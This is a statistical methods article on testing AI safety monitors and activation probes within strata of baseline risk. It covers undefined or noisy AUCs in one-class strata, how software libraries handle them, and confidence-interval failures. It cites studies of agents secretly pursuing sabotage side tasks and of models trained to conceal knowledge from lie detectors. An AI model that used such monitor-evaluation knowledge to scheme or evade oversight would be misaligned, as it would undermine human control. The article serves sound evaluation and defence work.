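# Empty and one-class strata when monitors are evaluated within levels of baseline risk

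## Testing a monitor within strata of baseline risk

In AI safety, a monitor scores the outputs of an AI system for misbehaviour or error. Each case it scores may be a single answer, one step of an agent's work or a whole transcript, and bad cases should get higher scores. An operator can then block the highest-scoring cases or send them to a person for review. To test the monitor, an auditor needs cases whose true status, called the label, is already established. Cases the monitor should flag are called positives, and cases it should let pass are called negatives.

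A text-only monitor works from what the AI system wrote and did, and is usually a second language model instructed to rate how suspicious the transcript is. An activation probe is a small classifier that works from the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to complete a hidden side task the user had not asked for. A language model judge marked the step at which each agent first turned to the side task. That step and all later ones were labelled positive, while earlier steps and all steps of the honest runs were labelled negative. The text-only monitors rated the transcript up to the step in question from 0 to 100, without access to the agent's private reasoning.

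Their main measure of success was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, also written AUROC). It can be calculated from cross-class pairs, which each contain one positive and one negative. Pairs from the same class are not counted. The monitor orders a pair correctly if it gives the positive the higher score. The AUC is the number of correctly ordered pairs, plus half the number of ties, divided by the total number of cross-class pairs. This equals the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counted as half. A monitor that scores every positive above every negative has an AUC of 1, and one that scores at random has an AUC of about 0.5.

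On SHADE-Arena, one collection of such agent tasks, the strongest probe reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text-only monitor. On BashArena, another collection, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

### What a high AUC leaves open

A probe with an AUC of 0.98 ranks cases very well, but it may do so by detecting something much easier to measure. Suppose that transcripts containing sabotage tend to be long. A probe that responds only to length will then have the same AUC as length itself, and the operator could have counted words instead. A baseline is a simple predictor of this kind, such as response length, question difficulty or a simple text classifier.

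The usual text classifier in this literature is TF-IDF with logistic regression, which weights words and short phrases by how distinctive they are and has no access to activations. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), it reaches AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak detection, where positives often contain slurs or stock attack phrases, but activations beat it by 13 points on sentiment. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports smaller gaps in detecting answers that flatter the user. The text classifier scored within 0.03 to 0.08 of the activation probe on the model Llama and within 0.01 to 0.03 on Gemma, so most of the probe's performance on Gemma could be matched from the wording alone.

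Medical statisticians know this problem from risk scores. White and Rapsomaniki (2014), in *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data*, applied a model that predicts heart disease and stroke from age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol to 349,137 people in 82 studies. They measured its performance with the C-index, which is related to the AUC and is used for data on when events happen. A model that includes age can easily distinguish a 45-year-old from a 75-year-old, but age alone would be enough to do that. When they adjusted the index to compare people of the same age, it fell substantially. The unadjusted index had also been higher in studies that recruited a wider range of ages, and this pattern disappeared after the adjustment, so part of the model's apparent performance had come from how the studies recruited people.

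One response is to subtract the baseline's performance from the probe's. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline without access to the model's internals, and reports the difference in percentage points. Similar comparisons have not shown a consistent pattern, and Hollinsworth and colleagues describe earlier results comparing probes with text-based monitors as mixed.

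Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, fitted a text-based monitor, a probe and a combination of the two in each of four settings. Adding the probe to the text monitor raised the AUC from 0.940 to 0.957 for spotting high-stakes requests and from 0.899 to 0.935 for predicting refusals, and the combination caught clearly more positives in both settings at a strict false-alarm limit. In the third setting, on attacks hidden in tool results, the combination caught one of 38 positives at the strict limit and the text monitor caught two. In the fourth, on web tasks, the AUC rose by 0.02 with a confidence interval that included zero. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools that turn activations into readable descriptions. These tools are not probes, but they are also meant to provide information that the text lacks. An AI agent had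 to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and it did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone.

Studies can reach opposite conclusions about lie detectors even when they test many of the same models. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to conceal something that their written reasoning showed they knew. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities fell to a balanced accuracy between 0.50 and 0.65, where balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers. A judge that read the reasoning still scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning made their beliefs legible. A few months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested larger probes, trained on more data, on seven of these models and one of their own. They obtained AUCs between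 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight.

Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Gao points out that a model's activations are a fixed function of the text it has processed, so anyone with the whole text and unlimited computing power could reconstruct them. Outperforming a word-count classifier therefore does not show that a probe used information the text lacked. Whether a monitor "adds something" is always relative to a baseline, and so is redundancy. A monitor is redundant with respect to a given baseline if its score carries no information about the label once the baseline score is known.

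A small average gain may also hide a larger gain on some cases. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained some monitors on a model's original activations and others on activations from altered replays of the same conversation, for instance with the question paraphrased. Monitors trained on the original activations beat the best of the others by at most 0.014 AUC. But on cases whose label flipped when the question was paraphrased, where all the monitors performed poorly, the advantage was often considerably larger.

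### Comparing cases of equal risk

Matching people on age suggests a more direct test than subtraction. The baseline gives each case an estimated probability of being positive, called its baseline-predicted risk. The auditor sorts the cases into strata, each covering one range of that risk, and checks whether the monitor still ranks positives above negatives within a stratum. The within-stratum AUC measures this. The baseline can contribute little or nothing to the ranking there, so any ordering that remains comes from the monitor. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, argue for the same restriction in hospitals because doctors choose whom to treat from among their own centre's patients, so a useful risk model must separate those patients from one another.

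In an invented example, a baseline that takes little compute sorts 2,000 transcripts into six strata, from A with the lowest predicted risk to F with the highest, and gives all transcripts in a stratum the same score.

| Stratum | Positives | Negatives | Total | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| B | 20 | 380 | 400 | 5% |
| C | 60 | 140 | 200 | 30% |
| D | 105 | 45 | 150 | 70% |
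| E | 95 | 5 | 100 | 95% |
| F | 150 | 0 | 150 | 100% |
| All | 430 | 1,570 | 2,000 | 21.5% |

Strata B to E are mixed, meaning that each holds at least one positive and at least one negative. Strata A and F are one-class because all the cases in each have the same label. None of the six is empty, but an empty stratum can easily arise. If the auditor had defined another stratum for a range of risk between C and D, and the baseline had given no transcript a risk in that range, that stratum would be empty.

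The baseline does very well on these transcripts, with an AUC of 0.973. There are 430 × 1,570 = 675,100 pairs of one positive and one negative transcript. The baseline orders 646,575 of them correctly, because the positive is in a higher stratum than the negative. In another 21,200 pairs, the two transcripts share a stratum and tie. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, which adds 10,600. The AUC is the total, 657,175, divided by 675,100.

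The same count can be split for any monitor. Every cross-class pair lies either inside one stratum or across two. If λ is the share of pairs that lie inside one stratum, then

pooled AUC = λ × within AUC + (1 − λ) × between AUC

The pooled AUC is the ordinary AUC over all pairs. The within AUC is the share of correctly ordered pairs, ties again counting half, among pairs inside a stratum, and the between AUC is the same share among pairs that span two strata. This version of the within AUC gives more weight to strata with more pairs; other ways of averaging exist. The identity needs no assumption about the monitor or the data, because it only splits the pairs into two groups and adds them up. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) gives it in this form for attempts at the same mathematics problem. An equivalent split of the C-index appeared earlier in survival analysis. *Deep Neural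 Networks for Semiparametric Frailty Models via H-likelihood* (2023) takes it from a 2010 paper by Van Oirbeek and Lesaffre.

In the invented data, λ is 21,200 / 675,100, or about 0.031. Suppose a monitor only reproduces the stratum, giving every transcript in A one score, every transcript in B a higher one, and so on. Every within-stratum pair is then a tie, and each tie counts as half, so the within AUC is exactly 0.5. The between AUC is 646,575 / 653,900, or 0.989. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.031 × 0.5 + 0.969 × 0.989, or about 0.973, the same as the baseline's. This monitor looks excellent on the pooled AUC alone, even though it adds no information to the baseline.

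Adding random noise to the copied score would make the within AUC vary around 0.5 instead of equaling it exactly. Real baselines often give many distinct scores, and a monitor that copies them can rank cases slightly better than chance inside a wide stratum, because risk still varies within it. A within AUC of 0.5 also does not show that a monitor is uninformative, because a monitor that ranks cases well in one stratum and in reverse order in another can average 0.5 while carrying plenty of information.

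Pooled AUC can also understate a good monitor's value. Suppose a monitor's scores depend on the label but not on what the baseline measures, so that it orders 90% of pairs correctly both within and between strata. Its pooled AUC is 0.90, well below the baseline's 0.973, and a ranking by pooled AUC would put it last, even though it separates positives from negatives within strata, where the baseline can only tie them. A monitor that keeps the baseline's order between strata and orders every within-stratum pair correctly has a pooled AUC of 0.989. Even perfect ordering within strata therefore adds only 0.016 to the baseline's AUC, because only 3% of the pairs lie within a stratum.

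Real differences between monitors are often about that size. The gap between the probe and the text-only monitor on SHADE-Arena was 0.010, which by itself is compatible with a large advantage among cases of equal risk or with none. Other measures can lead to a different conclusion from the same scores. At a threshold where only 1% of negatives set off an alarm, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that one of their probes caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the positives than a text-only monitor did on their largest Qwen agent. The within-stratum AUC directly compares monitors among cases of equal risk, which the pooled figure does not.

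A within-stratum AUC compares positives with negatives, so it can be computed only in strata that contain both. Stratum A has 1,000 negatives and no positives, and stratum F has 150 positives and no negatives. Neither yields an AUC, for the redundant monitor or for the perfect one. This is true whether the missing label could never have occurred in the stratum (a failure of positivity, or overlap) or just did not occur this time. When the monitor is in use, it will still score such transcripts, and an operator will still act on the scores. If the monitor does well in strata B to E, what may the auditor conclude about the 1,150 transcripts in A and F, which are more than half of the set?

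## Why AUC is undefined or noisy in nearly pure strata

Writing the within-stratum AUC as a formula shows exactly where it fails in strata A and F. If a stratum holds n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, its AUC is

AUC = (1 / (n₁ × n₀)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j)

where c(i, j) is 1 if positive i scores above negative j, ½ if the two tie and 0 if positive i scores below. The double sum has n₁ × n₀ terms. In stratum B that makes 20 × 380 = 7,600 terms. In stratum A it makes 0 × 1,000 = 0 terms, so the sum is 0, the divisor is 0, and the AUC is 0/0. The same happens in F, where n₀ is zero, and in an empty stratum, where both counts are.

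The expression 0/0 is undefined, and no number is a natural substitute for it. The transcripts in A are as compatible with an AUC of 1 as with an AUC of 0. Collecting a million more negatives would not change this, because there would still be no positive-negative pairs to compare. Positives with such a low predicted risk may well exist outside the sample, in which case the monitor has a true AUC at that level of risk, but the sample contains no information about it.

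### What software returns

Most auditors compute the AUC with a software library, and libraries differ in how they handle 0/0. In scikit-learn, a standard Python library for machine learning, the function roc_auc_score used to raise an error, as in the copy of version 0.23.1 hosted by Gemfury. Since December 2024 it has returned NaN ("not a number") with a warning, a change listed in scikit-learn's *Version 1.6* (2024). It does this whenever the labels do not take exactly two values, according to scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking*. Another function in the same file, det_curve, still raises an error. The development notes in scikit-learn's *Version 1.10* (2026) list no further change to the one-class result.

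An auditor could easily miss all this. The reference page for scikit-learn's *roc_auc_score* doesn't cover the one-class case, and other projects describe scikit-learn's behavior wrongly. XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, returns NaN, as scikit-learn does, but according to its documentation scikit-learn returns 0.5. scikit-fingerprints' *skfp.metrics.auroc_score* wraps the scikit-learn function and lets the user choose between an error, NaN and any number, but its documentation still lists the error as scikit-learn's default.

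Some libraries return a number when AUC is undefined. In an older version of TorchMetrics, the function returns 0 with a warning when a class is missing, although the documentation calls the score "meaningless" in that case. The zero still appears in an example in TorchMetrics' *AUROC*, which scores four cases against five possible classes, taking each class in turn as the positive one. No case belongs to the fifth class, so it gets 0.0000, which lowers the average over the classes from 0.6667 to 0.5333. PyTorch's *Source code for torcheval.metrics.functional.classification.auroc* fills in 0.5 instead. XGBoost has a similar default for two other ranking measures, giving a list with no positives a score of 1 unless the user asks for 0.

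nicetoolbox, a toolkit that computes AUCs group by group, skips one-class groups and logs a warning with their counts.

These choices matter when the auditor averages over strata. Suppose one monitor has an AUC of 0.5 in each of strata B to E, and another has 0.9 in each. The table gives each monitor's average, with all included strata weighted equally.

| Treatment of A and F | Monitor at 0.5 | Monitor at 0.9 |
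|---|---|---|
| Skip them | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Fill in 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.767 |
| Fill in 0 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Fill in 1 | 0.667 | 0.933 |

Filling in 0 makes the uninformative monitor look as if it ranked cases backwards. Filling in 1 gives it 0.667, more than the good monitor gets when the filler is 0. Filling in 0.5 counts the two untestable strata as ones where the monitor did no better than chance, even though the value seems neutral, and shrinks the gap between the monitors from 0.4 to 0.267. Weighting strata by their number of cases makes the distortion worse, because A and F hold 57.5% of the transcripts. With a filler of 0.5, the good monitor's average falls to 0.67.

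Skipping is the only treatment in the table that leaves both monitors' measured values unchanged, but if it is done silently, the auditor can't tell which strata the average covers. In NumPy, the usual Python library for array arithmetic, the ordinary mean of a list containing NaN is NaN, which alerts the auditor. The function nanmean ignores NaN entries and returns 0.900, with no indication that this describes 850 transcripts rather than 2,000. The strata included can also change between test sets. If one test set contains a single positive from stratum A and another contains none, the first average covers five strata and the second covers four, so a difference between the averages may be unrelated to the monitor.

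If we weight each stratum by its number of cross-class pairs, as in the within AUC of the earlier identity, A and F get zero weight, so the filler doesn't affect the result. The code still has to remove NaN explicitly, because zero times NaN is NaN.

### Noise when one class is rare

A single positive in stratum A would be enough to make scikit-learn return a number without a warning. That number would be almost worthless.

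To see how noisy an AUC is, take a monitor that is uninformative within the stratum, so that positives and negatives draw their scores from the same distribution, and suppose that no two scores tie. Its expected AUC is 0.5. Mann and Whitney (1947), in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger*, derived the mean and variance of U, the number of pairs in which the case from one group exceeds the case from the other. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *U test* gives the variance as n₁n₀(n₁ + n₀ + 1)/12. The AUC is U divided by n₁n₀, so its variance is U's variance divided by the square of n₁n₀:

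variance of AUC = (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀)

The formula follows from counting how pairs overlap. A single pair is a coin flip, with variance 1/4. Two pairs with no case in common are independent. Two pairs that share a positive are not, because a positive with a high score tends to beat both negatives. The chance that it beats both is 1/3, since it must be the highest of three, whereas two independent coin flips would both succeed with probability 1/4. The covariance is the difference, 1/12, and the same holds for two pairs that share a negative. Each pair shares its positive with n₀ − 1 other pairs and its negative with n₁ − 1 others, which gives

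(1 / (n₁ × n₀)) × [1/4 + (n₀ − 1)/12 + (n₁ − 1)/12]

and this simplifies to the formula above. The large number of pairs in a stratum is therefore misleading as a measure of evidence. Stratum E has 475 pairs, but they all reuse the same five negatives.

| Stratum | Cases in the rarer class | Pairs | Standard deviation | Range for about 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20 | 7,600 | 0.066 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
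| C | 60 | 8,400 | 0.045 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| D | 45 | 4,725 | 0.052 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| E | 5 | 475 | 0.133 | 0.24 to 0.76 |

An AUC of 0.75 in stratum C would be more than five standard deviations above chance. In stratum E, an uninformative monitor would reach 0.75 in about 3% of samples. If the auditor averages the four strata's AUCs with equal weight, E alone accounts for about two-thirds of the average's variance.

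The formula gives the variance of the AUC for an uninformative monitor, so it shows how easily chance could produce a given AUC. It is not a margin of error for a good monitor, whose AUC usually varies less. Ties reduce the variance, and *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (2018) includes a correction for them. The variance is zero for the redundant monitor that ties every pair in a stratum.

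With one positive and n₀ negatives, the AUC is the share of negatives that score below that positive. If the monitor is uninformative, the positive is equally likely to land at any position in the ranking, so the AUC is equally likely to be 0, 1/n₀, 2/n₀ and so on up to 1. With 99 negatives, an uninformative monitor has a 10% chance of an AUC above 0.9 and a 1% chance of a perfect score. The standard deviation of its AUC is 0.316 with 10 negatives, 0.292 with 100 and 0.289 with 1,000. It never falls below 1/√12, about 0.289, because extra negatives only locate the one positive more precisely within their distribution, without reducing the uncertainty about where another positive would fall.

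More generally, if the rarer class has m cases and the other class M, the variance can be rewritten as

(1 / (12m)) × (1 + (m + 1)/M)

The second factor is always greater than 1, so the standard deviation exceeds 1/√(12m). For stratum E, where m is 5, this lower bound is 0.129, so the standard deviation could fall only from 0.133 to just above 0.129, however many positives the auditor added. Reducing it to 0.05 would take at least 34 negatives.

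The balance between classes can therefore matter more than the number of cases. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested deception probes on 27 scenarios, each with one honest and one deceptive version. They noted that these 54 examples were their smallest test set and added another with 742. Matched versions of a scenario are not quite independent. If they were, the standard deviation for 27 positives and 27 negatives would be 0.079, well below the 0.133 of stratum E, which has almost twice as many cases.

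The same problem appears whenever an AI system makes very few mistakes. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, gave several models 172 examination questions and used the AUROC to measure how well the probability each model attached to its answers separated correct answers from wrong ones. The model Jev got 12 questions wrong in Spanish and had an AUROC of 0.904. If its probabilities were unrelated to correctness, the AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.087 with 12 errors, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-6 Luna made four errors, for which the standard deviation would be about 0.146. GPT-6 Sol made only one, on a question about preventing hip fractures, so its AUROC would depend entirely on the probability it gave to that answer, and the standard deviation would be 0.29.

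### Why the usual intervals fail

A confidence interval should warn readers about this noise, but the common methods break down in the strata where the warning is most needed.

DeLong's method, the usual formula for the standard error of an AUC, first gives each positive a value equal to the share of negatives it outscores. Each negative likewise gets the share of positives that outscore it. The method then takes the sample variance of each set of values, divides it by the number of cases in that class, and adds the two results. With one positive, the sample variance of the first set is a sum of zero divided by n₁ − 1, which is also zero, so the method produces 0/0 again.

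Perfect separation causes a different failure. If every positive outscores every negative, all the values in both sets equal 1, so both sample variances are zero. The interval then runs from 1 to 1, as if the monitor's AUC were known exactly. This can happen by luck in a small stratum. An uninformative monitor can rank two positives among eight negatives in 45 equally likely ways, one of which puts both positives at the top. It would therefore get an AUC of 1 with a zero-width interval in about 2% of such strata.

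*Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) also builds the variance of the AUC from one component per class. Its implementation keeps each corrected component above a small positive constant to protect against errors in small samples. This prevents a variance of zero, but when a component would otherwise fall below the constant, its value is set by the constant rather than the data.

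The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed cases with replacement, so a resample can miss a rare class entirely. Suppose a stratum has 100 cases, one of them positive. Each draw misses the positive with probability 0.99, so a resample of 100 draws misses it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The AUC is then 0/0. If the software fills in 0.5, more than a third of the bootstrap results will be 0.5. If it fills in 0, the interval extends down to 0 regardless of the scores.

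Dropping the failed resamples makes the interval much too narrow. Every remaining resample contains the same positive, perhaps several times, with the same score. If that positive outscored 90 of the 99 negatives, the bootstrap AUCs have a standard deviation of about 0.03, which reflects only the changing mix of negatives. The main uncertainty is which positive the auditor collected, and the bootstrap cannot vary that. An uninformative monitor's AUC has a standard deviation of 0.29 in a stratum of this kind, roughly ten times as large.

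Some bootstraps resample positives and negatives separately, so every resample contains both classes. But if the stratum has only one positive, every resample reuses it, and the interval is just as narrow. No version of the bootstrap works when the classes are perfectly separated, because every resample is perfectly separated too.

A test of whether the monitor is uninformative is more robust. A permutation test shuffles the labels within the stratum many times and counts how often the shuffled AUC is at least as high as the real one. Its result is valid even with tiny counts, though it may be weak. For example, a single positive ranked above nine negatives gives a p-value of 0.1, the lowest possible in that stratum. Mann and Whitney tabulated the exact probabilities for samples of up to eight cases per group and found the distribution almost normal at that size. The test does not give a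 range of plausible values for a good monitor's AUC, and it cannot help with a one-class stratum because shuffling identical labels changes nothing. Scikit-learn's notes for version 1.10 list a new warning in its permutation test for data in which every group has only one label.

### Minimum counts

Auditors can avoid the worst of these failures by requiring a minimum number of cases from each class. A program that skips only one-class groups, as nicetoolbox does, effectively sets that minimum at one, so it includes strata whose AUC is almost entirely due to chance.

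Requiring at least five cases per class keeps all four mixed strata in the example, including E. It avoids the undefined DeLong variance and makes bootstrap resamples unlikely to lose a class. The chance that a resample misses a class with m cases is at most about e⁻ᵐ, which is 37% for one case and 0.7% for five. The minimum does little to reduce noise, however. With exactly five positives and five negatives, an uninformative monitor's AUC has a standard deviation of 0.19 and could easily reach 0.8.

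eval_toolkit's *Stratified PR-AUC & the gap-flag report* describes a rule of ten per class. The toolkit checks whether a classifier relies on a feature such as text length by discarding the shortest and longest texts, by default a quarter at each end, and measuring performance again on the rest. It stops with an error if either class has fewer than ten cases in the part that remains. Its measure is the area under the precision–recall curve and not the AUC, but a rare class causes trouble for both. In the running example, this rule would exclude E and keep B, C and D.

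Yet a stratum with ten positives and ten negatives would pass the rule of ten with a standard deviation of 0.132, almost the same as the 0.133 of the excluded stratum E. A minimum count limits how far the result can depend on one or two cases, but it does not guarantee a precise estimate. An auditor who wants precision can set a limit on the standard deviation itself. A limit of 0.1 would exclude both strata and require at least nine cases in the rarer class, however large the other class.

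The share of positives caught at a 1% false-alarm rate needs a separate rule, because in a stratum with fewer than 100 negatives a single false alarm exceeds 1%. Stratum D has 45 negatives, so one false alarm is a rate of 2.2%, and the threshold has to lie above the highest-scoring negative. The reported figure would be the share caught with zero observed false alarms, and one negative with an unusually high score could change it greatly.

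Requiring at least 100 negatives makes it possible to observe a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it does not make the estimate precise. If a threshold has a true false-alarm rate of 1%, a sample of 100 negatives will contain no false alarms about 37% of the time. The rule also needs a minimum number of positives, because stratum A passes with 1,000 negatives but has no positives to detect.

The auditor should fix any such rule before looking at the monitor's scores. A rule that depends only on class counts cannot favour the strata where the monitor happened to do well, but dropping a stratum because its AUC looks odd can.

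### What a one-class stratum still shows

When a stratum contains only one class, its AUC is undefined, but the auditor can still measure how a fixed threshold performs on that class. Suppose the operator plans to flag transcripts that score above a threshold chosen on other data. In stratum A, where all 1,000 transcripts are negative, the auditor can count how many exceed it. If 12 do, the false-alarm rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 2.1%. If none do, the rate is probably below about 0.3%. In stratum F, where all 150 transcripts are positive, if 144 exceed the same threshold, the detection rate is 96%, with an interval from about 91% to 98%.

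Rates like these can be estimated well even when an AUC cannot. In the study by Madrid-García and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy was 171 out of 172, with an interval from 96.8% to 99.9%, but one error was far too few to test its confidence scores. The false-alarm rate in A is also directly useful in practice, because half of the transcripts in the example are in that stratum and a rate of 1.2% means 12 unnecessary reviews for every 1,000 transcripts there.

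The threshold has to come from outside the stratum. If the auditor sets it at the score that 1% of A's own negatives exceed, the false-alarm rate in A will be 1% for every monitor.

Neither rate shows that the monitor can tell positives from negatives. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a perfect false-alarm rate in A, and one that flags everything has a perfect detection rate in F. Discrimination at a given level of risk is the difference between how the monitor scores positives and negatives at that level, and it can't be measured in A or F because each contains only one class.

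Combining the two rates does not solve the problem, because they come from opposite ends of the baseline's scale. With a threshold between its scores for C and D, the redundant monitor, which only reproduces the stratum, raises no false alarms in A and catches every positive in F. It correctly orders all 150,000 pairs of one positive from F and one negative from A, and so does the baseline.

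## Why one-class strata arise

How the auditor should handle a one-class stratum such as A depends on why it contains no positives. A larger sample may contain some if positives occur at that level of risk and none happened to turn up, but not if the labelling rules make a positive impossible there. The stratum could also be an artefact, for example if the auditor fits the baseline on the same cases it is used to stratify.

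### Positivity

Medical researchers meet the same problem when they estimate a treatment's effect from patient records. Treated patients often differ from untreated ones in age or health, so the researchers compare patients who are alike in those respects. This requires both treated and untreated patients of each kind. Positivity, or overlap, is the assumption that every kind of person has some chance of receiving each treatment. Researchers often summarize a patient's characteristics with a propensity score, the probability that someone with those characteristics gets the treatment. Positivity then means that everyone's score is above 0 and below 1.

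In an audit, the label (positive or negative) takes the place of the treatment, and the baseline's inputs, such as response length, take the place of age and health. Baseline-predicted risk then corresponds to the propensity score, and the monitor's score corresponds to the patient's outcome. The auditor compares the monitor's scores for positives and negatives of equal risk, as the researcher compares the outcomes of treated and untreated patients with equal propensity scores. Positivity here means that both classes have a non-zero probability at every level of baseline-predicted risk.

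The analogy stops there, because the auditor is not estimating a causal effect. Nobody assigns a transcript to be sabotage, and it doesn't matter how the monitor would have scored the same transcript had it been honest. The auditor also doesn't have to assume, as a medical study does, that no unmeasured difference between the groups affects the outcome. Differences between positives and negatives that the baseline misses are what a good monitor should pick up.

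Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish structural violations, which they call deterministic, from chance violations, which they call stochastic. In a structural violation, some group cannot receive a treatment. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* notes, for example, that under current guidelines patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs. In a chance violation, members of the group could have received the treatment but nobody in the sample did. Zhu, Mitra and Roy (2021), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors*, describe a sample in which no man aged 35 to 45 gets the treatment, although such men have a small chance of getting it.

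The data can look the same whether a class is impossible in a stratum or only rare. Zivich and colleagues construct a sample in which all 15 people in one group received the treatment, and describe two populations it could have come from. In one, nobody in the group can go untreated. In the other, each person has a 1% chance of going untreated. Even then, all 15 people would receive the treatment 86% of the time (0.99¹⁵), so the sample provides little evidence about which population it came from.

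### A strong baseline

The better a baseline predicts the label, the fewer cases it leaves in the middle of the risk scale. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, prove a version of this for treatments, and the proof carries over to labels. Suppose every case's true risk r, given the baseline's inputs, lies between η and 1 − η for some η below 0.5, such as 0.05. Any classifier that uses only those inputs is right with probability r when it calls a case positive and 1 − r when it calls a case negative. Neither probability can exceed 1 − η. The classifier's accuracy is the average of these probabilities over all cases, so it cannot exceed 1 − η either.

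For an audit, the useful direction is the reverse. If a classifier built on the baseline's inputs is right on 97% of new cases, then risk cannot stay between 0.05 and 0.95 everywhere, since that would cap accuracy at 95%. The same reasoning limits how many cases can lie in that range. Let s be the share of cases with a risk from η to 1 − η. The classifier is right at most 1 − η of the time on those cases and at best always right on the others. Its accuracy is therefore at most 1 − s × η, which rearranges to

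s ≤ (1 − accuracy) / η

At an accuracy of 99%, no more than 20% of cases can have a risk between 0.05 and 0.95.

Accuracy is a crude guide, though, because when only 2% of cases are positive, calling every case negative is 98% accurate without using a baseline. The inequality can also be very loose. It gives only a limit, and to calculate the actual share we need to assume something about how the baseline's scores are distributed.

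A standard assumption is the equal-variance normal model. Negatives' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and positives' scores follow the same curve shifted up by a distance d. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's is then normal with mean d and variance 2, so

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If a share π of all cases is positive, Bayes' rule gives the risk r of a case with score x:

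ln(r / (1 − r)) = ln(π / (1 − π)) + d × x − d²/2

For a baseline with an AUC of 0.95 and equal numbers of positives and negatives, d is √2 × 1.645 = 2.326, d²/2 is 2.706, and the term with π is zero. A risk of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, and ln 19 is 2.944, so this risk corresponds to a score of (2.944 + 2.706) / 2.326 = 2.429. A risk of 0.05 corresponds to a score of (−2.944 + 2.706) / 2.326 = −0.103. The share of negatives between these two scores is Φ(2.429) − Φ(−0.103) = 0.992 − 0.459 = 0.533. By symmetry the share of positives is the same, so about 53% of cases have a risk between 0.05 and 0.95.

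The same calculation for other baselines gives the following shares of cases in that range.

| Baseline AUC | Half of cases positive | 5% of cases positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 97% | 30% |
| 0.90 | 76% | 21% |
| 0.95 | 53% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 22% | 7% |

With an AUC of 0.99 and balanced classes, the best possible accuracy is 95%. At that accuracy, the inequality above still allows every case to lie in the range, but in this model 22% of cases do.

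The right-hand column is low even for a mediocre baseline because the average risk is already 0.05, so every case that the baseline places below average is excluded. A stratum with a risk below 0.05 can still contain both classes if it is large enough. For example, ten thousand cases at a risk of 2% will include about 200 positives. The chance that a stratum is one-class depends on the expected number of cases in its rarer class, and a strong baseline makes that number small in the outer strata unless they are very large.

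In the normal model, risk never reaches 0 or 1, so positivity always holds and a big enough sample would make any stratum mixed. But D'Amour and colleagues point out that no fixed η > 0 keeps the risk between η and 1 − η for normal scores unless the two distributions are identical. The risk gets arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 far enough out on the scale. Any normal baseline that beats chance therefore has some scores at which one class is extremely rare.

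Baselines with many inputs make one-class strata more likely. Medical researchers like to adjust for many characteristics so that the patients they compare are alike, but *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that each added characteristic makes the treatment more predictable and overlap less plausible. D'Amour and colleagues show that if risk stays between η and 1 − η, there is a ceiling on the evidence that all the inputs together can carry about the class. With 10,000 inputs, each can add on average at most a ten-thousandth of that ceiling. A text classifier with thousands of informative words will easily exceed it. The auditor faces the same trade-off, since beating a richer baseline is a more impressive result for a monitor, but the richer baseline leaves fewer cases on which to show it.

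A single input can be enough to produce one-class strata. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied language models that fall into a loop and repeat themselves until they hit a limit of 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They used three open models to sample ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, and trained activation probes to flag the responses that looped. They also tried a rule based only on length, which flags any response that reached the limit.

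| Model | AUC, length rule | AUC, probe | Degenerate responses at the limit | Healthy responses at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 0.9990 | 0.9994 | 140 | 9 |
| Llama | 0.9988 | 0.9986 | 417 | 8 |
| Mistral | 0.9995 | 0.9916 | 444 | 6 |

The AUCs are for the main test set, but the counts also include a second test set with prompts from other sources. The length rule does so well because every degenerate response reaches the limit and only 0.1% to 0.2% of healthy ones in the main test set do. The rule ties the degenerate responses with those few healthy ones and ranks them above all the other healthy responses.

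An auditor who used the length rule as the baseline would get two strata. Responses that ended before the limit are all negative, so AUC is undefined for them. Those that reached the limit are 94% to 99% positive, with six to nine negatives per model. With so few negatives, the AUC of an uninformative monitor has a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.12. These data are therefore barely enough to test whether the probe adds anything to length when it classifies finished responses.

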